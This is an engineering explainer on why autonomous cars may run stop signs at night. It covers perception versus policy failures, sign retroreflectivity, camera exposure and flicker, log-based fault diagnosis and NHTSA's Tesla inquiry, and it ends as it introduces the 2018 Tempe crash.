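# When a self-driving car misses stop signs at night: telling perception failures from decision failures, and testing perception before deployment

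## How a car gets from a stop sign to a stop, and where it can fail

A self-driving car's driving stack is the hardware and software that turn sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers usually divide its work into perception and policy. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a scene estimate, a record of the lanes, road users, signs and signal colours around the car at one moment, with a confidence level for each. The policy, also called the planner or decision layer, uses the scene estimate to choose the car's motion.

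If a car stops at stop signs by day but drives through them at night, an observer on the pavement can't tell why. The most obvious explanation, which may well be right, is that the cameras work badly in the dark and perception misses the signs. But the car would behave the same way if perception reported every sign and the policy had learned to brake on some other cue that is common by day and rare after dark, such as a car ahead slowing down. It would also do so if perception recognised signs at the same distance as by day but the car drove faster at night, or if a filter between the detector and the policy discarded detections that were a little too small or too faint.

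### From the sign to the brakes

A stop begins when light from the sign reaches a camera. The car relies almost entirely on cameras at this stage. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), explains that signs and signals are small, finely detailed, symbolic and often dependent on colour, so lidar and radar usually add only position or some robustness. A car with three kinds of sensor may therefore have only one that can read the sign. The sign must also be in the camera's view. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes how version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, uses two cameras to keep traffic lights in view. A telephoto camera with a 25 mm lens makes distant lights large enough to detect, but it often loses them when the road bends or the car gets very close, so a 6 mm wide-angle camera fills in.

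Software then has to find the sign in the image and read its type. A passing lorry or a moment of blur can hide a sign in a single frame, so stacks commonly combine several frames. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme for traffic lights. It keeps the current frame and the two before it, with weights of 3 for the newest, 2 for the next and 1 for the oldest. It multiplies each weight by 3 if the frame showed red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection, and the colour with the highest total wins. One new red frame after two green ones scores 9 against 6, so the stack reports red at once. A red light that appeared only in the oldest frame still wins, 3 to 0, if the detector has found nothing since, but it is lost after one more empty frame, so this kind of memory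 covers only short dropouts.

The sign or light may also apply to a different lane. *TLD-READY* (2024) addresses this for traffic lights with software that detects the arrows on the road surface, identifies which ones apply to the car, and matches those to the symbols on the lights. Zhao and colleagues still list linking signs to lanes, and signs to rules, among the open problems.

Many stacks check what the camera finds against a detailed map prebuilt by the developer. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) uses a map to predict where each traffic light should appear and which movements it governs. Autoware, another open-source stack, does much the same, and once it has a route it looks only at the lights on that route. For stop signs, the map can also determine where the car stops. The module described in Autoware's *Stop Line* takes the stop line from the map,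 inserts a stop point into the planned path, sets the speed beyond that point to zero, and lets the car proceed once it has stood still for a set time. None of those steps uses a camera image of the sign, so a car that works this way should stop at a mapped sign at night just as it does by day, provided it can still locate itself on the map. A difference between a car's behavior by day and by night is therefore a small clue to its design.

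Any detection that passes these steps enters the scene estimate. The policy must then plan to stop at the line, and the control software and brakes must carry out that plan. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that faults at an early stage of a perception system propagate through it, so the stage where an engineer first notices a problem may not be the one that failed.

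### Perception failure and policy failure

A missed stop is a perception failure if the car's scene estimate was wrong or became right too late, and a policy failure if the estimate was adequate in time but the car still took the wrong action. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, drew a similar distinction when it opened an investigation into Tesla cars that had run red lights. It listed the capability to detect signals, display them to the driver and respond to them (NHTSA, 2025).

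"Adequate" needs a definition of its own, because no scene estimate is ever exact. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) offers one. Let $s$ be the true state of the scene, $x$ the raw sensor and map data, and $\hat{s}(x)$ the estimate that perception makes from them. The policy $\pi$ picks an action for any state, and $Q(s,a)$ scores how good action $a$ is in state $s$. The estimate is good enough if

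$$Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}(x))) \ge Q(s,\pi(s)) - \epsilon$$

The action the policy picks from the estimate must be almost as good in the real scene as the one it would have picked from the true state, with a loss of at most $\epsilon$. Under the paper's definition, perception may fall short of this standard with some small probability $\delta$.

On this test, an error matters only if it affects the driving. Misreading the left-turn signal does not matter if the car is going straight on. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) gives the example of an object 50 metres off the side of the road, which requires no action whether or not the sensors detect it. But a small error in position can matter a great deal. In an example from the 2017 paper, a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead and the estimate of its position is off by 5 metres. That error of about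 3 per cent is enough to place the vehicle at the roadside when it is really in the car's own lane, so the car would not brake when it needs to brake hard.

When the test is used to find faults, it has to use a policy that obeys stop signs. If it uses the car's own policy, and that policy and the scores behind it give no weight to stop signs, the car drives on whether or not the sign is in the estimate. The two sides of the inequality then differ only by $\epsilon$, and perception passes no matter how little it detects.

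When a car misses a stop sign and drives through it, perception may not be the only fault, because the driving policy might not have stopped the car even if perception had detected the sign. *VLAN* (2026), a study of models that give navigation assistance, illustrates this problem. It sorts each run by whether the model named the right obstacle and whether its predicted path succeeded. For the two models with the lowest success rates, most failures (63.4 and 61.4 per cent) had both the wrong obstacle and an unsuccessful path. Better perception could have prevented at most that share of the failures, and possibly less, since a bad planner can fail with good information too.

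Decision failures can be a more likely cause than perception failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives the driving policy separate failure rates for hazards that perception detects on time, detects late or fails to detect. In one of its studies, most of the risk came from the policy's mistakes after timely, correct detection, because perception failures were rare. That result depends on the parameters, and the modeled car is unlike one that runs stop signs every night.

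The opposite of missing a stop sign is a false stop, in which the car brakes for a sign that does not exist or does not apply to it. The 2017 paper calls the perceptual version a "ghost" and notes that it can be dangerous at speed, when the car brakes hard with another vehicle behind. If an engineer makes a detector report fainter shapes as stop signs, it will miss fewer real signs at night but also report more that do not exist. The miss rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a detector, because a car that braked for every red shape would miss no signs but make many false stops.

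The repair depends on whether perception or policy failed. A perception failure calls for work on the cameras, the exposure settings, the detector or its night-time training images. A policy failure calls for changes to the policy's rules, examples or training objective, and more pictures of stop signs in the dark will do little to fix it. Fixes also do not always work. Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses, and the following year Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator was looking into whether the recall had worked.

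### Mixed failures

Some missed stops fit neither definition cleanly, and it is better to call them mixed than to force them.

A correct detection can be lost between modules. The system that Schmidt and colleagues built deliberately drops very small sign detections so that only signs near enough to act on reach the planner. That is reasonable, but if such a threshold is too strict, the planner never receives a sign that the detector found. Strictly, this is a perception failure, since the scene estimate lacks the sign, but retraining the detector would not fix it.

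The map can also be wrong. For the car to stop at a mapped stop line, Autoware's *Stop line* requires a separate map entry that links the line to a stop sign and to the lane. If the mapmaker forgets that entry, the stop line module will not stop the car there, whatever the cameras detect.

Remote human assistants can also be part of the chain. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus, sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals, received the answer "No" and drove on.

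Failures are hardest to classify when perception is uncertain. Suppose perception gives a faint roadside shape a 40 per cent chance of being a stop sign, and four in ten such shapes really are stop signs. The policy is designed to ignore anything below 50 per cent, so when the shape is a stop sign, the car runs it. The estimate was correct and as good as the image allowed, and the policy worked as specified. The fault lies in the 50 per cent threshold, which treats a missed stop and a needless slowdown as equally bad.

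### Modular stacks and end-to-end networks

Everything above depends on having a scene estimate to inspect. A modular stack provides one because perception and policy are separate programs, and the estimate passes between them in a form an engineer can read. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, say this design makes debugging easier and lets engineers replace one component at a time. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes being able to pinpoint the malfunctioning module as part of the design's main advantage.

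An end-to-end network is a single neural network that learns to turn camera images into a driving path without producing a readable estimate of the scene in between. Nebot and Berrio Perez say the industry turned decisively towards such networks in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Training typically starts with imitation, where the network learns to predict what human drivers did, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and smooth driving.

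Such a network can still fail in both ways. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a learned planner that samples 60 candidate paths and then selects one. The planner's failures include a collision with a vehicle that the perception encoder missed, which looks like a perception failure, and a scene in which the selector ranked an unsafe path above feasible ones, which looks like a policy failure. These were easy to tell apart because the planner has named parts. In a network without named parts, no field in the log is labeled "stop sign", and the sign's presence may be encoded somewhere in millions of internal numbers or not at all. Engineers have to examine those numbers to find out, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one fact from the network's internal activity.

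A car's behaviour alone reveals little about whether it failed to see a sign or failed to act on it. Schmidt and colleagues added their recogniser to two driving agents built on language models and tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator. Driving scores rose by up to 14 per cent for one agent and 7 per cent for the other. The recogniser's messages both reported that the light was red and included an instruction to stop, so the gains don't show that the agents had been unable to see the lights and signs. An agent that had detected the light but given it too little weight might have improved just as much.

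The two designs are the ends of a range. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes intermediate stacks that keep some separate modules and train them together, partly because a fully end-to-end design is harder to debug and verify. How hard it is to tell a perception failure from a decision failure in a given car depends on how much of a readable scene estimate its makers kept and whether the policy uses it.

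### What else changes at night

Night-time approaches to a stop sign (an approach is one drive up to one sign) differ from day-time ones in more than darkness. Traffic is usually thinner at night, which matters most for networks that learned by imitation.

Imitation learning trains a network to predict what the human driver did, and the network can use any cue that predicts it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) recounts a textbook example in which the training images include the dashboard, and the network learns to brake when the brake indicator is already lit. Researchers call this causal confusion. A related problem is the copycat problem, in which a planner mostly extends its own past motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) point out in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that tests on ordinary driving data hide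 this problem, because the future in those data usually does resemble the recent past. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that more data cannot remove the shortcut in the classic cases, because the shortcut is an exact solution of the imitation problem.

During the day, there is often a car ahead that brakes at the stop sign. A network could get most daytime stops right by slowing whenever that car slows, while giving the sign itself hardly any weight. At night, when the road is empty, the network would lose that cue and drive through, even if the sign is perfectly clear in the image. This is conjecture for stop signs, but the mechanism is familiar enough that nobody should rule it out just because the failures happen at night.

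Speed also varies, and perception that is early enough at one speed can be too late at a higher one. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 3 metres per second squared, that is about 32 metres from 50 km/h and about 46 metres from 60 km/h, before any allowance for reaction time. If perception recognises the sign at 40 metres in both cases, the slower car can stop at that rate and the faster one cannot. Here too, the failure is partly late perception and partly a policy that drove too fast for it. Heavy traffic can give perception more time. A car that crawls over the last 50 metres at 20 km/h takes nine seconds, which at ten frames a second gives perception 90 frames in which to find the sign, compared with 36 at 50 km/h.

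Simply comparing daytime stops with night-time stops therefore mixes the effect of light with the effects of traffic and speed. A fairer comparison matches approaches by speed and by whether there was a car ahead. Quiet roads early on a summer morning are useful because they have daylight but little traffic. If a car also misses stop signs there, it probably has a problem that better night vision will not fix.

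## What darkness does to the image of a sign or traffic light

Once an engineer has matched approaches for speed and traffic, the remaining difference is the light. A detector can only find a stop sign that the camera has captured, so it makes sense to check whether the sign was in the image at all before retraining the detector. At night, a camera often gets too little light from stop signs, because most give off none of their own, and too much from traffic lights, which are lamps seen against a dark street.

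### How much light comes back from a stop sign

On an unlit road, nearly all the light a camera receives from a stop sign comes from the car's own headlamps. An ordinary painted board would scatter that light in every direction, so sign makers use sheeting with tiny glass beads or prisms that return it roughly towards its source. This is called retroreflection. Sørensen (2012), in *Performance of retroreflective road equipment*, estimates that it makes objects 10 to 1,000 times brighter in headlamp light. The sheeting does this by concentrating the light into a beam that typically extends only 2 to 3 degrees either side of its centre. Sørensen warns that the light is still barely sufficient in many conditions.

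Because the beam is narrow, the camera's position matters. The observation angle is the angle, measured at the sign, between the headlamp and the camera, and sheeting returns less light as this angle grows. NMF's *Performance based requirements for retroreflective road signs* (2012), from a Nordic group of road administrations and researchers, puts a passenger car's headlamps 0.65 metres above the road and the driver's eyes at 1.20 metres. A camera at eye height is 0.55 metres above the lamps, which makes an angle of about 0.35 degrees from 91 metres away and 0.7 degrees from 44 metres. In a lorry, with lamps at 0.80 metres and eyes at 2.20, the angle at 91 metres is about 0.9 degrees. Like a lorry driver's eyes, a camera on a robotaxi's roof is well above the headlamps, so it may see a dimmer sign than a camera behind the car's windscreen.

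What a camera responds to is the sign's luminance, or brightness per unit of area. With two headlamps it is

$$L = \frac{I_1R_1 + I_2R_2}{D^2}$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the lamps' intensities in the direction of the sign, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sheeting's coefficients of retroreflection for each lamp, and $D$ is the distance. (The formula ignores a small correction for signs that do not face the car squarely.) The $D^2$ suggests that a sign gets much brighter as the car approaches, but two things work against that. The sign rises out of the brighter part of the low beam, so the light that falls on it grows only as about $D^{-1.4}$ by Sørensen's estimate, and the observation angle widens. Suitable sheeting keeps the luminance roughly constant over a range of distances. A sign that is too dim at 90 metres may therefore be hardly any brighter at 45, although it will be twice as wide in the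 image.

Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so signs receive only the weak light above the beam's cut-off. Sørensen gives the average intensity of this light as 75 candela for clean European headlamps. A normal thin film of road dirt scatters some of the main beam upwards and raises the intensity to about 150 candela, so washing the headlamps can make signs darker.

The US standard for the sheeting is in the Federal Highway Administration's manual on signs and signals, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). For white letters on red, the combination on a stop sign, the minimum coefficient is 35 candela per lux per square metre for the white and 7 for the red, and the white must be at least three times as reflective as the red. These values are for an observation angle of 0.2 degrees, with the light arriving 4 degrees away from square on. A road agency can comply even if some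 of its signs are below the minimum, as long as it uses a suitable method to maintain them. Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, say it is not rare for signs to fall short, including some on major roads. Sun, weather and pollution fade the sheeting, and dirt collects on it.

Dew and frost can dim even a new sign. Hildebrand and Bergin (2004), in *Traffic Sign Retroreflectivity and the Canadian Environment*, put samples of new sheeting outdoors in New Brunswick for five months and measured their coefficient of retroreflection whenever dew or frost formed. Dew cut the coefficient by 41 to 88 per cent, depending on the sheeting, and full frost cover by 69 to 95 per cent. The table applies the study's averages for "high intensity" sheeting, a common mid-range grade, to a stop sign 91 metres away. It assumes two slightly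 dirty headlamps that each send 150 candela towards the sign.

| Condition of the sign | Coefficient, white / red | Luminance at 91 m, white / red (cd/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| New, dry | 292 / 65 | 10.6 / 2.4 |
| New, with dew | 82 / 19 | 3.0 / 0.7 |
| New, fully frosted | 52 / 10 | 1.9 / 0.4 |
| At the FHWA minimum, dry | 35 / 7 | 1.3 / 0.3 |

The true luminances are probably somewhat lower, because the observation angle at 91 metres is wider than 0.2 degrees. A review that the U.S. Department of Transportation summarises recommends at least 3.4 candela per square metre for white lettering, because legibility falls rapidly below that. This recommendation is for human drivers, and a camera may do better or worse, but even the new sign falls below it when covered in dew. The cheapest sheeting, "engineering grade", does worse still. The retroreflectivity of Hildebrand and Bergin's white sample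 fell from 71 to 29 in dew, which is below the minimum for stop signs.

Dew and frost tend to form on clear, calm, humid nights. If a car misses a sign on such nights but stops for it on cloudy or windy ones, someone should inspect the sign before changing the software.

### How large the sign is in the image

A sign can be bright enough and still be too small. What matters is its size at the required distance, where the car must have recognised it in order to stop. This is the braking distance given earlier, for speed $v$ and braking rate $a$, plus the distance the car covers during a reaction delay $t$:

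$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) with a delay of 0.5 seconds covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. Comfortable braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes another 81 metres, for a total of 91 metres. Hard braking at 6 metres per second squared reduces the total to 44 metres, but that is close to an emergency stop, and a designer shouldn't count on it for every stop sign.

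FHWA specifies a stop sign 30 inches (0.76 metres) across for single-lane approaches on ordinary roads, and 36 inches for multi-lane ones. For a camera whose image is $N$ pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle $\theta$, an object of width $W$ near the centre of the view covers

$$w = \frac{N}{2\tan(\theta/2)} \cdot \frac{W}{d}$$

pixels. The table gives the results for two cameras with images 1,920 pixels wide. The letters on a standard stop sign are a third of its height.

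| | Comfortable braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Required distance at 45 mph | 91 m | 44 m |
| Sign width, 50° camera | 17 pixels | 36 pixels |
| Letter height, 50° camera | 6 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Sign width, 120° camera | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Letter height, 120° camera | 1.5 pixels | 3 pixels |

A sign five pixels wide appears as a reddish dot, with no legible letters or recognisable shape. An octagon's corners stick out beyond a circle of the same width by only 8 per cent of the radius, which is 0.2 pixels in the 120° camera and 0.7 in the 50° one. (The formula assumes an ordinary lens. A fisheye lens that spreads its pixels evenly over 120 degrees would put about 8 pixels across the sign, which is still very few.) A wide-angle camera can therefore fail at this speed even in broad daylight. By day, though, the software can also use the post, the kerb and the junction behind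 the sign, much of which is dark at night.

### Exposure, noise and blur

A camera in the dark can keep its shutter open longer to collect more light, which reduces the grain, or noise, in the image. Noise arises because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects 100 photons on average, the count varies by about 10 from frame to frame, or 10 per cent. If it collects only 25, the count varies by about 5, or 20 per cent. The camera can also raise its gain, which amplifies the signal electronically, but this amplifies the noise too, so the picture becomes brighter without containing any more information about the sign.

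Long exposures cause motion blur. If the car turns at 5 degrees per second, as it might on a gentle bend, an exposure of 1/30 second smears the image by a sixth of a degree, or 6 pixels in the 50° camera. At 91 metres the sign is 17 pixels wide and its letters are 6 pixels high, so the lettering becomes unreadable and the edges of the octagon spread over a third of its width. Cutting the exposure to 1/120 second reduces the smear to 1.5 pixels, but the sensor then collects a quarter of the light and the relative noise doubles. Using the wider camera doesn't help, because it shrinks the smear and the sign by the same proportion.

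Forward motion also blurs signs, and the blur grows as the car gets closer. If a car is driving straight at 45 mph and a sign stands 5 metres to the right of its path, a 1/30-second exposure smears the sign's image by less than a pixel from 91 metres away and by about 3.6 pixels from 44 metres.

Researchers who collect night images face the same trade-off. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded matching day and night images on a closed test track. At night they slowed the camera from ten frames a second to six to allow longer exposures, and drove at only about 9 mph, partly to avoid blur. At 45 mph, the same exposure would give roughly five times as much blur from forward motion. Kassing and colleagues drove around Virginia and North Carolina with GoPro cameras on a large SUV and scored how legible the lettering on road signs was in the images. The lettering was easy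 to read at 200, 400 and 500 feet by day, although small letters became less legible with distance, but legibility was poor at night. They attributed this partly to the cameras and recommended using one that can take night pictures without motion blur. A camera that captures legible signs by day may therefore fail to do so at night, although the result doesn't show how a purpose-built car camera would perform.

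Glare also reduces contrast. When an oncoming car's headlamps shine into the lens, the glass and any dirt on it scatter some of the light, spreading a faint veil over the whole image. Suppose the veil adds the equivalent of 1 candela per square metre everywhere. On a stop sign at the FHWA minimum, the white rises from 1.3 to 2.3 and the red from 0.3 to 1.3, so the white goes from five times as bright as the red to less than twice as bright. A longer exposure doesn't recover the contrast, because it brightens the veil as much as the sign.

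### Why a red light can turn white

Darkness can make traffic lights somewhat easier to detect. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports static tests of a detector for the flashing blue lights on emergency vehicles. Detection was nearly perfect up to 20 to 30 metres by day and up to 40 to 50 metres at night, because the lamp stood out better in the dark. Beyond 60 metres, the lamp was too small in the image to recognise reliably, even at night.

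The colour is more easily lost. A colour camera has separate pixels for red, green and blue light, and each has a maximum reading, say 255. Suppose a red traffic light gives readings of 100 in red, 20 in green and 10 in blue with a short exposure. With an exposure ten times as long, the readings should be 1,000, 200 and 100, but the red pixel stops at 255. The camera records 255, 200 and 100, a pale orange that software could classify as amber. With thirty times the original exposure, all three pixels reach their maximum, so the red light appears white and no later processing can recover its colour from those pixels.

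Light that scatters in the lens forms a halo around the lamp. Because the halo is dimmer than the lamp, it often keeps its colour after the centre has gone white. But the halo also hides detail. *NightIQA* (2026), a set of night images for testing how well AI models judge picture quality, includes a street lamp whose halo and starburst hide the lamp's structure. The test counts this as a separate fault from the mottled noise in the picture's dark sky. One picture can easily have both, because the same exposure can be too short for the sky and too long for the lamp.

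By day, software can also use a lamp's position, since red is at the top of a vertical signal. At night the black housing may disappear into the background, leaving a single glowing disc with no reference for its position. A standard US lamp is about 0.3 metres across, or 7 pixels in the 50° camera at 91 metres, and its halo can easily cover the places where the other two lamps should be. A map that records the height of each lamp helps if the car knows its own position and tilt precisely enough.

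Cameras can handle the range of brightness by merging several exposures, long ones for the dark street and short ones for the lamps, into one high dynamic range (HDR) image. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and faintest light that a sensor can record at once. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security research on car cameras, says that HDR sensors are common in cars, but that merging exposures taken one after another can create false detail around fast-moving objects.

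A camera with a short exposure can record a working LED traffic light as unlit, because many LED lamps switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. Suppose an LED traffic light on US mains power pulses 120 times a second and is lit for 40 per cent of each cycle. It is then on for 3.3 milliseconds and off for 5. A 1-millisecond exposure has about a 48 per cent chance of falling entirely within the dark part, in which case the image shows no lamp lit. Any exposure longer than 5 milliseconds catches some light, so a night camera's 1/30-second exposure avoids the problem. The short exposure in an HDR set, which is there to preserve the lamp's colour, can still miss the light.

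Taking more frames may not help much. At 30 frames a second, the lamp goes through exactly four cycles between frames, so a camera that captures it in its dark phase will probably do so again in the next two frames. The three-frame vote that Schmidt and colleagues used, described earlier, drops a red light at the third frame in a row without a detection.

Many car sensors now include LED flicker mitigation, often by proprietary methods, according to *SoK*. This can reduce dynamic range. eeNews Europe's *CMOS automotive camera with LED flicker mitigation and HDR imaging* lists one Sony sensor's range as 120 decibels normally and 110 when HDR and flicker mitigation run together. That is a drop from a million to one to about 316,000 to one, which is about a third of the original range but still very wide.

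### Standards for car cameras

Until recently, two suppliers could describe the same camera weakness with different numbers. The IEEE Standards Association working group that set out to fix this describes "considerable ambiguity" in how the industry measured image quality on its *P2020* page. IEEE (2025) published the resulting standard, IEEE 2020-2024, in March 2025. It covers most of the faults described above, including flare, flicker, noise, dynamic range and contrast. For noise, the group adapted existing digital camera tests for cars. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (2022) says the tests had to allow for conditions including fisheye lenses, HDR scenes, near-infrared imaging and a wider range of temperatures.

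The standard's stated purpose is to specify methods and metrics. A car maker can use it to compare two cameras on the same scale, or to check that a supplier's camera performs as promised. A good score does not show that a particular car can recognise a worn stop sign from 91 metres, since that also depends on the headlamps, the windscreen, the speed and the sign.

### What lidar, radar and infrared cameras can add

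Lidar emits its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, and retroreflective sheeting returns its pulses strongly. Kassing and colleagues cite researchers who used this to map signs in three dimensions. Lidar might even identify a stop sign by shape alone, because FHWA reserves the octagon for stop signs, but too few beams hit a distant sign to show its shape. The lidar on Wang and colleagues' car has 128 beams spread over 40 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, they are half a metre apart at 91 metres, so only one or two cross a stop sign. At 44 metres, about three do. That isn't enough to count corners, but it is enough to detect a flat, highly reflective object at the right height beside the road, which is a useful reason for checking that part of the camera image more closely.

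Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. It measures the reflections of its own pulses, so it can locate the housing, but a lit red lamp and an unlit one reflect those pulses in much the same way. Radar has the same limitation and gives much coarser detail. It may detect a sign as a piece of metal, but not what is painted on it.

Near-infrared cameras can use their own infrared lamps to make a sign's reflective sheeting shine without dazzling anyone. But their images have no colour, and many red dyes and inks let near-infrared light through, so the white letters may barely stand out from the red background. These cameras can also miss LED signals, which emit nearly all their light in a narrow visible band. Thermal cameras detect heat, so they are good at finding pedestrians and animals, but they show little contrast between a sign's letters, red background and post, which are all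 at nearly the same temperature.

### Checking the raw image

When a car has missed a stop sign at night, a simple first test is therefore to look at the raw image, which is the sensor's output before any software has brightened, smoothed or compressed it. Compressed video is a poor substitute because compression tends to remove the faint, fine detail that the test is meant to check.

The engineer takes the frames recorded at the required distance and a little before it, works out from a map or a daytime drive where the sign should be, and enlarges that patch. The engineer first measures how many pixels the sign covers, whether any have reached their maximum value, how far the smear extends, and whether the difference between the sign and its background is larger than the noise. The engineer then mixes the patch with similar patches of roadside that contain no sign and shows them to people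 who don't know which is which, because a few reddish pixels will look convincing to someone who already knows that a stop sign is there.

Testing a single frame may be too harsh, because the car captures many. Averaging nine well-aligned frames cuts random noise to a third. At 30 frames a second this takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph covers 6 metres, so the engineer should use frames from before the 91-metre point. A neural network can also sometimes detect a pattern in the noise that people miss. To check fairly, the engineer should therefore also train a detector on equally dark and blurred patches, with and without signs, and test whether it beats guessing on patches it has not seen.

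If neither people nor the detector can recognise the sign in the image, the image lacks the necessary information, and retraining the detector will not recover it. A network might still learn to infer a sign from the stop line or the layout of the junction. This could be useful, but the network would report signs that don't exist at similar-looking junctions. Fixing the problem requires a longer lens, a better sensor, different exposure settings, more light, a map entry or a lower speed.

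If the sign is clear in the raw image but missing from the processed one, the fault is in the processing, perhaps a noise filter that removes small, faint objects. If the sign is clear in both, the fault comes after the camera, most likely in the detector, although the policy may have failed to act on a sign that the detector found.

Whether a sign is recognisable in a dark image often depends on distance. The same sign can be unrecognisable at 91 metres and obvious at 60. A car that first recognises it at 60 metres can still stop comfortably from about 36 mph, so driving 9 mph slower on dark roads may be the cheapest fix until better cameras are fitted.

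## Reading the record of a missed stop

The raw image shows whether the camera captured the sign. An engineer needs the car's log to find out what happened next. On a well-equipped test car, the log records the detector's output, the scene estimate, the planned path and the brake commands many times a second. Faults pass from one stage to the next, so it is safer to start at the sign than to work backwards from the brakes.

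### From the sign forwards

The engineer first establishes the ground truth, meaning what was really there. For a missed stop sign, this means checking whether a sign stood at that junction on that night, facing the car's lane, with no branch or parked lorry in front of it. The engineer can check this with a site visit or another vehicle's footage, but not with the car's own perception, which may be the part that failed. For a traffic light, the signal controller usually keeps a record of which lamp was lit.

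The next step is to check the timestamps. A camera frame may carry the time the shutter opened, the time the detector finished with the image or the time the computer wrote it to disk, and these can differ by 0.2 seconds. At 45 mph the car covers 4 metres in that time, which matters only in borderline cases. Clocks on separate machines can differ by more. If the signal controller's clock is off by two seconds, a legal entry on yellow can look like a red-light violation. The usual remedy is to find an event in both records, such as the light changing, and shift one set of timestamps until the two agree.

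The engineer then follows the sign through the stack, from the image to the brakes, and compares each stage's output with what that stage should have produced from its input. The first fault is in the first stage that turned good input into bad output.

That may not be the only fault, so the last step is to ask whether later stages could still have saved the stop. If the sign enters the scene estimate at distance $d$ from the line, while the car is travelling at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to react, rearranging the earlier formula for the required distance gives the braking it needs:

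$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}$$

Suppose the sign first appears in the perception output 55 metres before the line, the car is doing 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) and the delay is 0.5 seconds. To stop at the line, the car must brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, which is uncomfortable but well within the grip of ordinary tyres on a dry road. If the car drives through because the policy never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, perception was late and the policy also failed to make a stop that was still possible. If the sign had first appeared at 25 metres, stopping would have required 13.5 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The policy could not have stopped the car in time, although it should still have braked.

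Logs can be misleading in two ways. Many record only changes, so a gap may mean that nothing changed rather than that nothing was there. And a log without fault codes doesn't show that everything worked, because a detector usually can't report a sign it missed.

A log also can't show what the policy would have done if perception had reported the sign. Finding out requires replaying the log with the sign added, which the next section covers.

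### The timeline NHTSA asked Tesla for

Engineers who want a template can borrow one from the US regulator. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, numbered PE25012, into Tesla cars that had broken traffic laws with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that December, has eleven numbered requests. The fifth is for a timeline of every incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. A car at 45 mph covers about 600 metres in 30 seconds, so the timeline would include the whole approach to a stop sign. These are the items that matter most for a missed stop:

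| What NHTSA asked for | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Whether any automation was engaged | Whether the software or the driver was driving |
| Faults and degraded modes | Whether the system had already detected a problem in itself |
| The signals, signs and markings the system perceived, and whether it was right | Whether perception failed |
| Conflicts between perception and map data | Whether the map or the camera was wrong |
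| What the car displayed to the driver | What warning the driver had |
| The planned movement and target lane | Whether the policy intended to stop |
| Steering, brake and accelerator inputs | Whether the driver overrode the car |

The most useful comparison is between the perceived signal and the plan, because it separates perception failures from policy failures.

The list needs additions before it suits a missed stop sign. Its item on perception covers traffic signals, lane-use signs, wrong-way signs and road markings, but not stop signs. It also relies on Tesla to judge whether its own perception system was accurate, although a separate request for logs and video should let NHTSA check some of the answers. An engineer should add the car's distance from the sign when the sign first appeared in the scene estimate, the confidence assigned to the sign, the raw frames from that part of the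 approach, and both the braking the policy commanded and the braking the car achieved.

Filling in such timelines is slow. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) states that in January Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, to find the relevant incidents. Tesla expected to process about ten incidents a week after that. The letter lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, so even those would take eight weeks if none overlapped. NHTSA (2026) later moved the final deadline for the timelines to 17 April. It also let Tesla supply a written narrative for incidents where the agreed data were not available. For those incidents, the regulator gets the company's account of what happened and has much less evidence to check it against.

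The investigation appears to be still open, at the preliminary stage where it began. In April 2026 Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) described a series of meetings between NHTSA and Tesla about it. (A separate investigation, into how FSD copes with reduced visibility, had moved to a more advanced stage the month before.)

### The Tempe crash

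The public can rarely see a full log, but one crash in the dark has a detailed published timeline. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. There was no stop sign, but the record can be read the same way. People still cite the crash as an example of what darkness does to self-driving cars. In their 2026 paper on night images, for example, Wang and colleagues write that the car "failed to detect a pedestrian" on a dark night.

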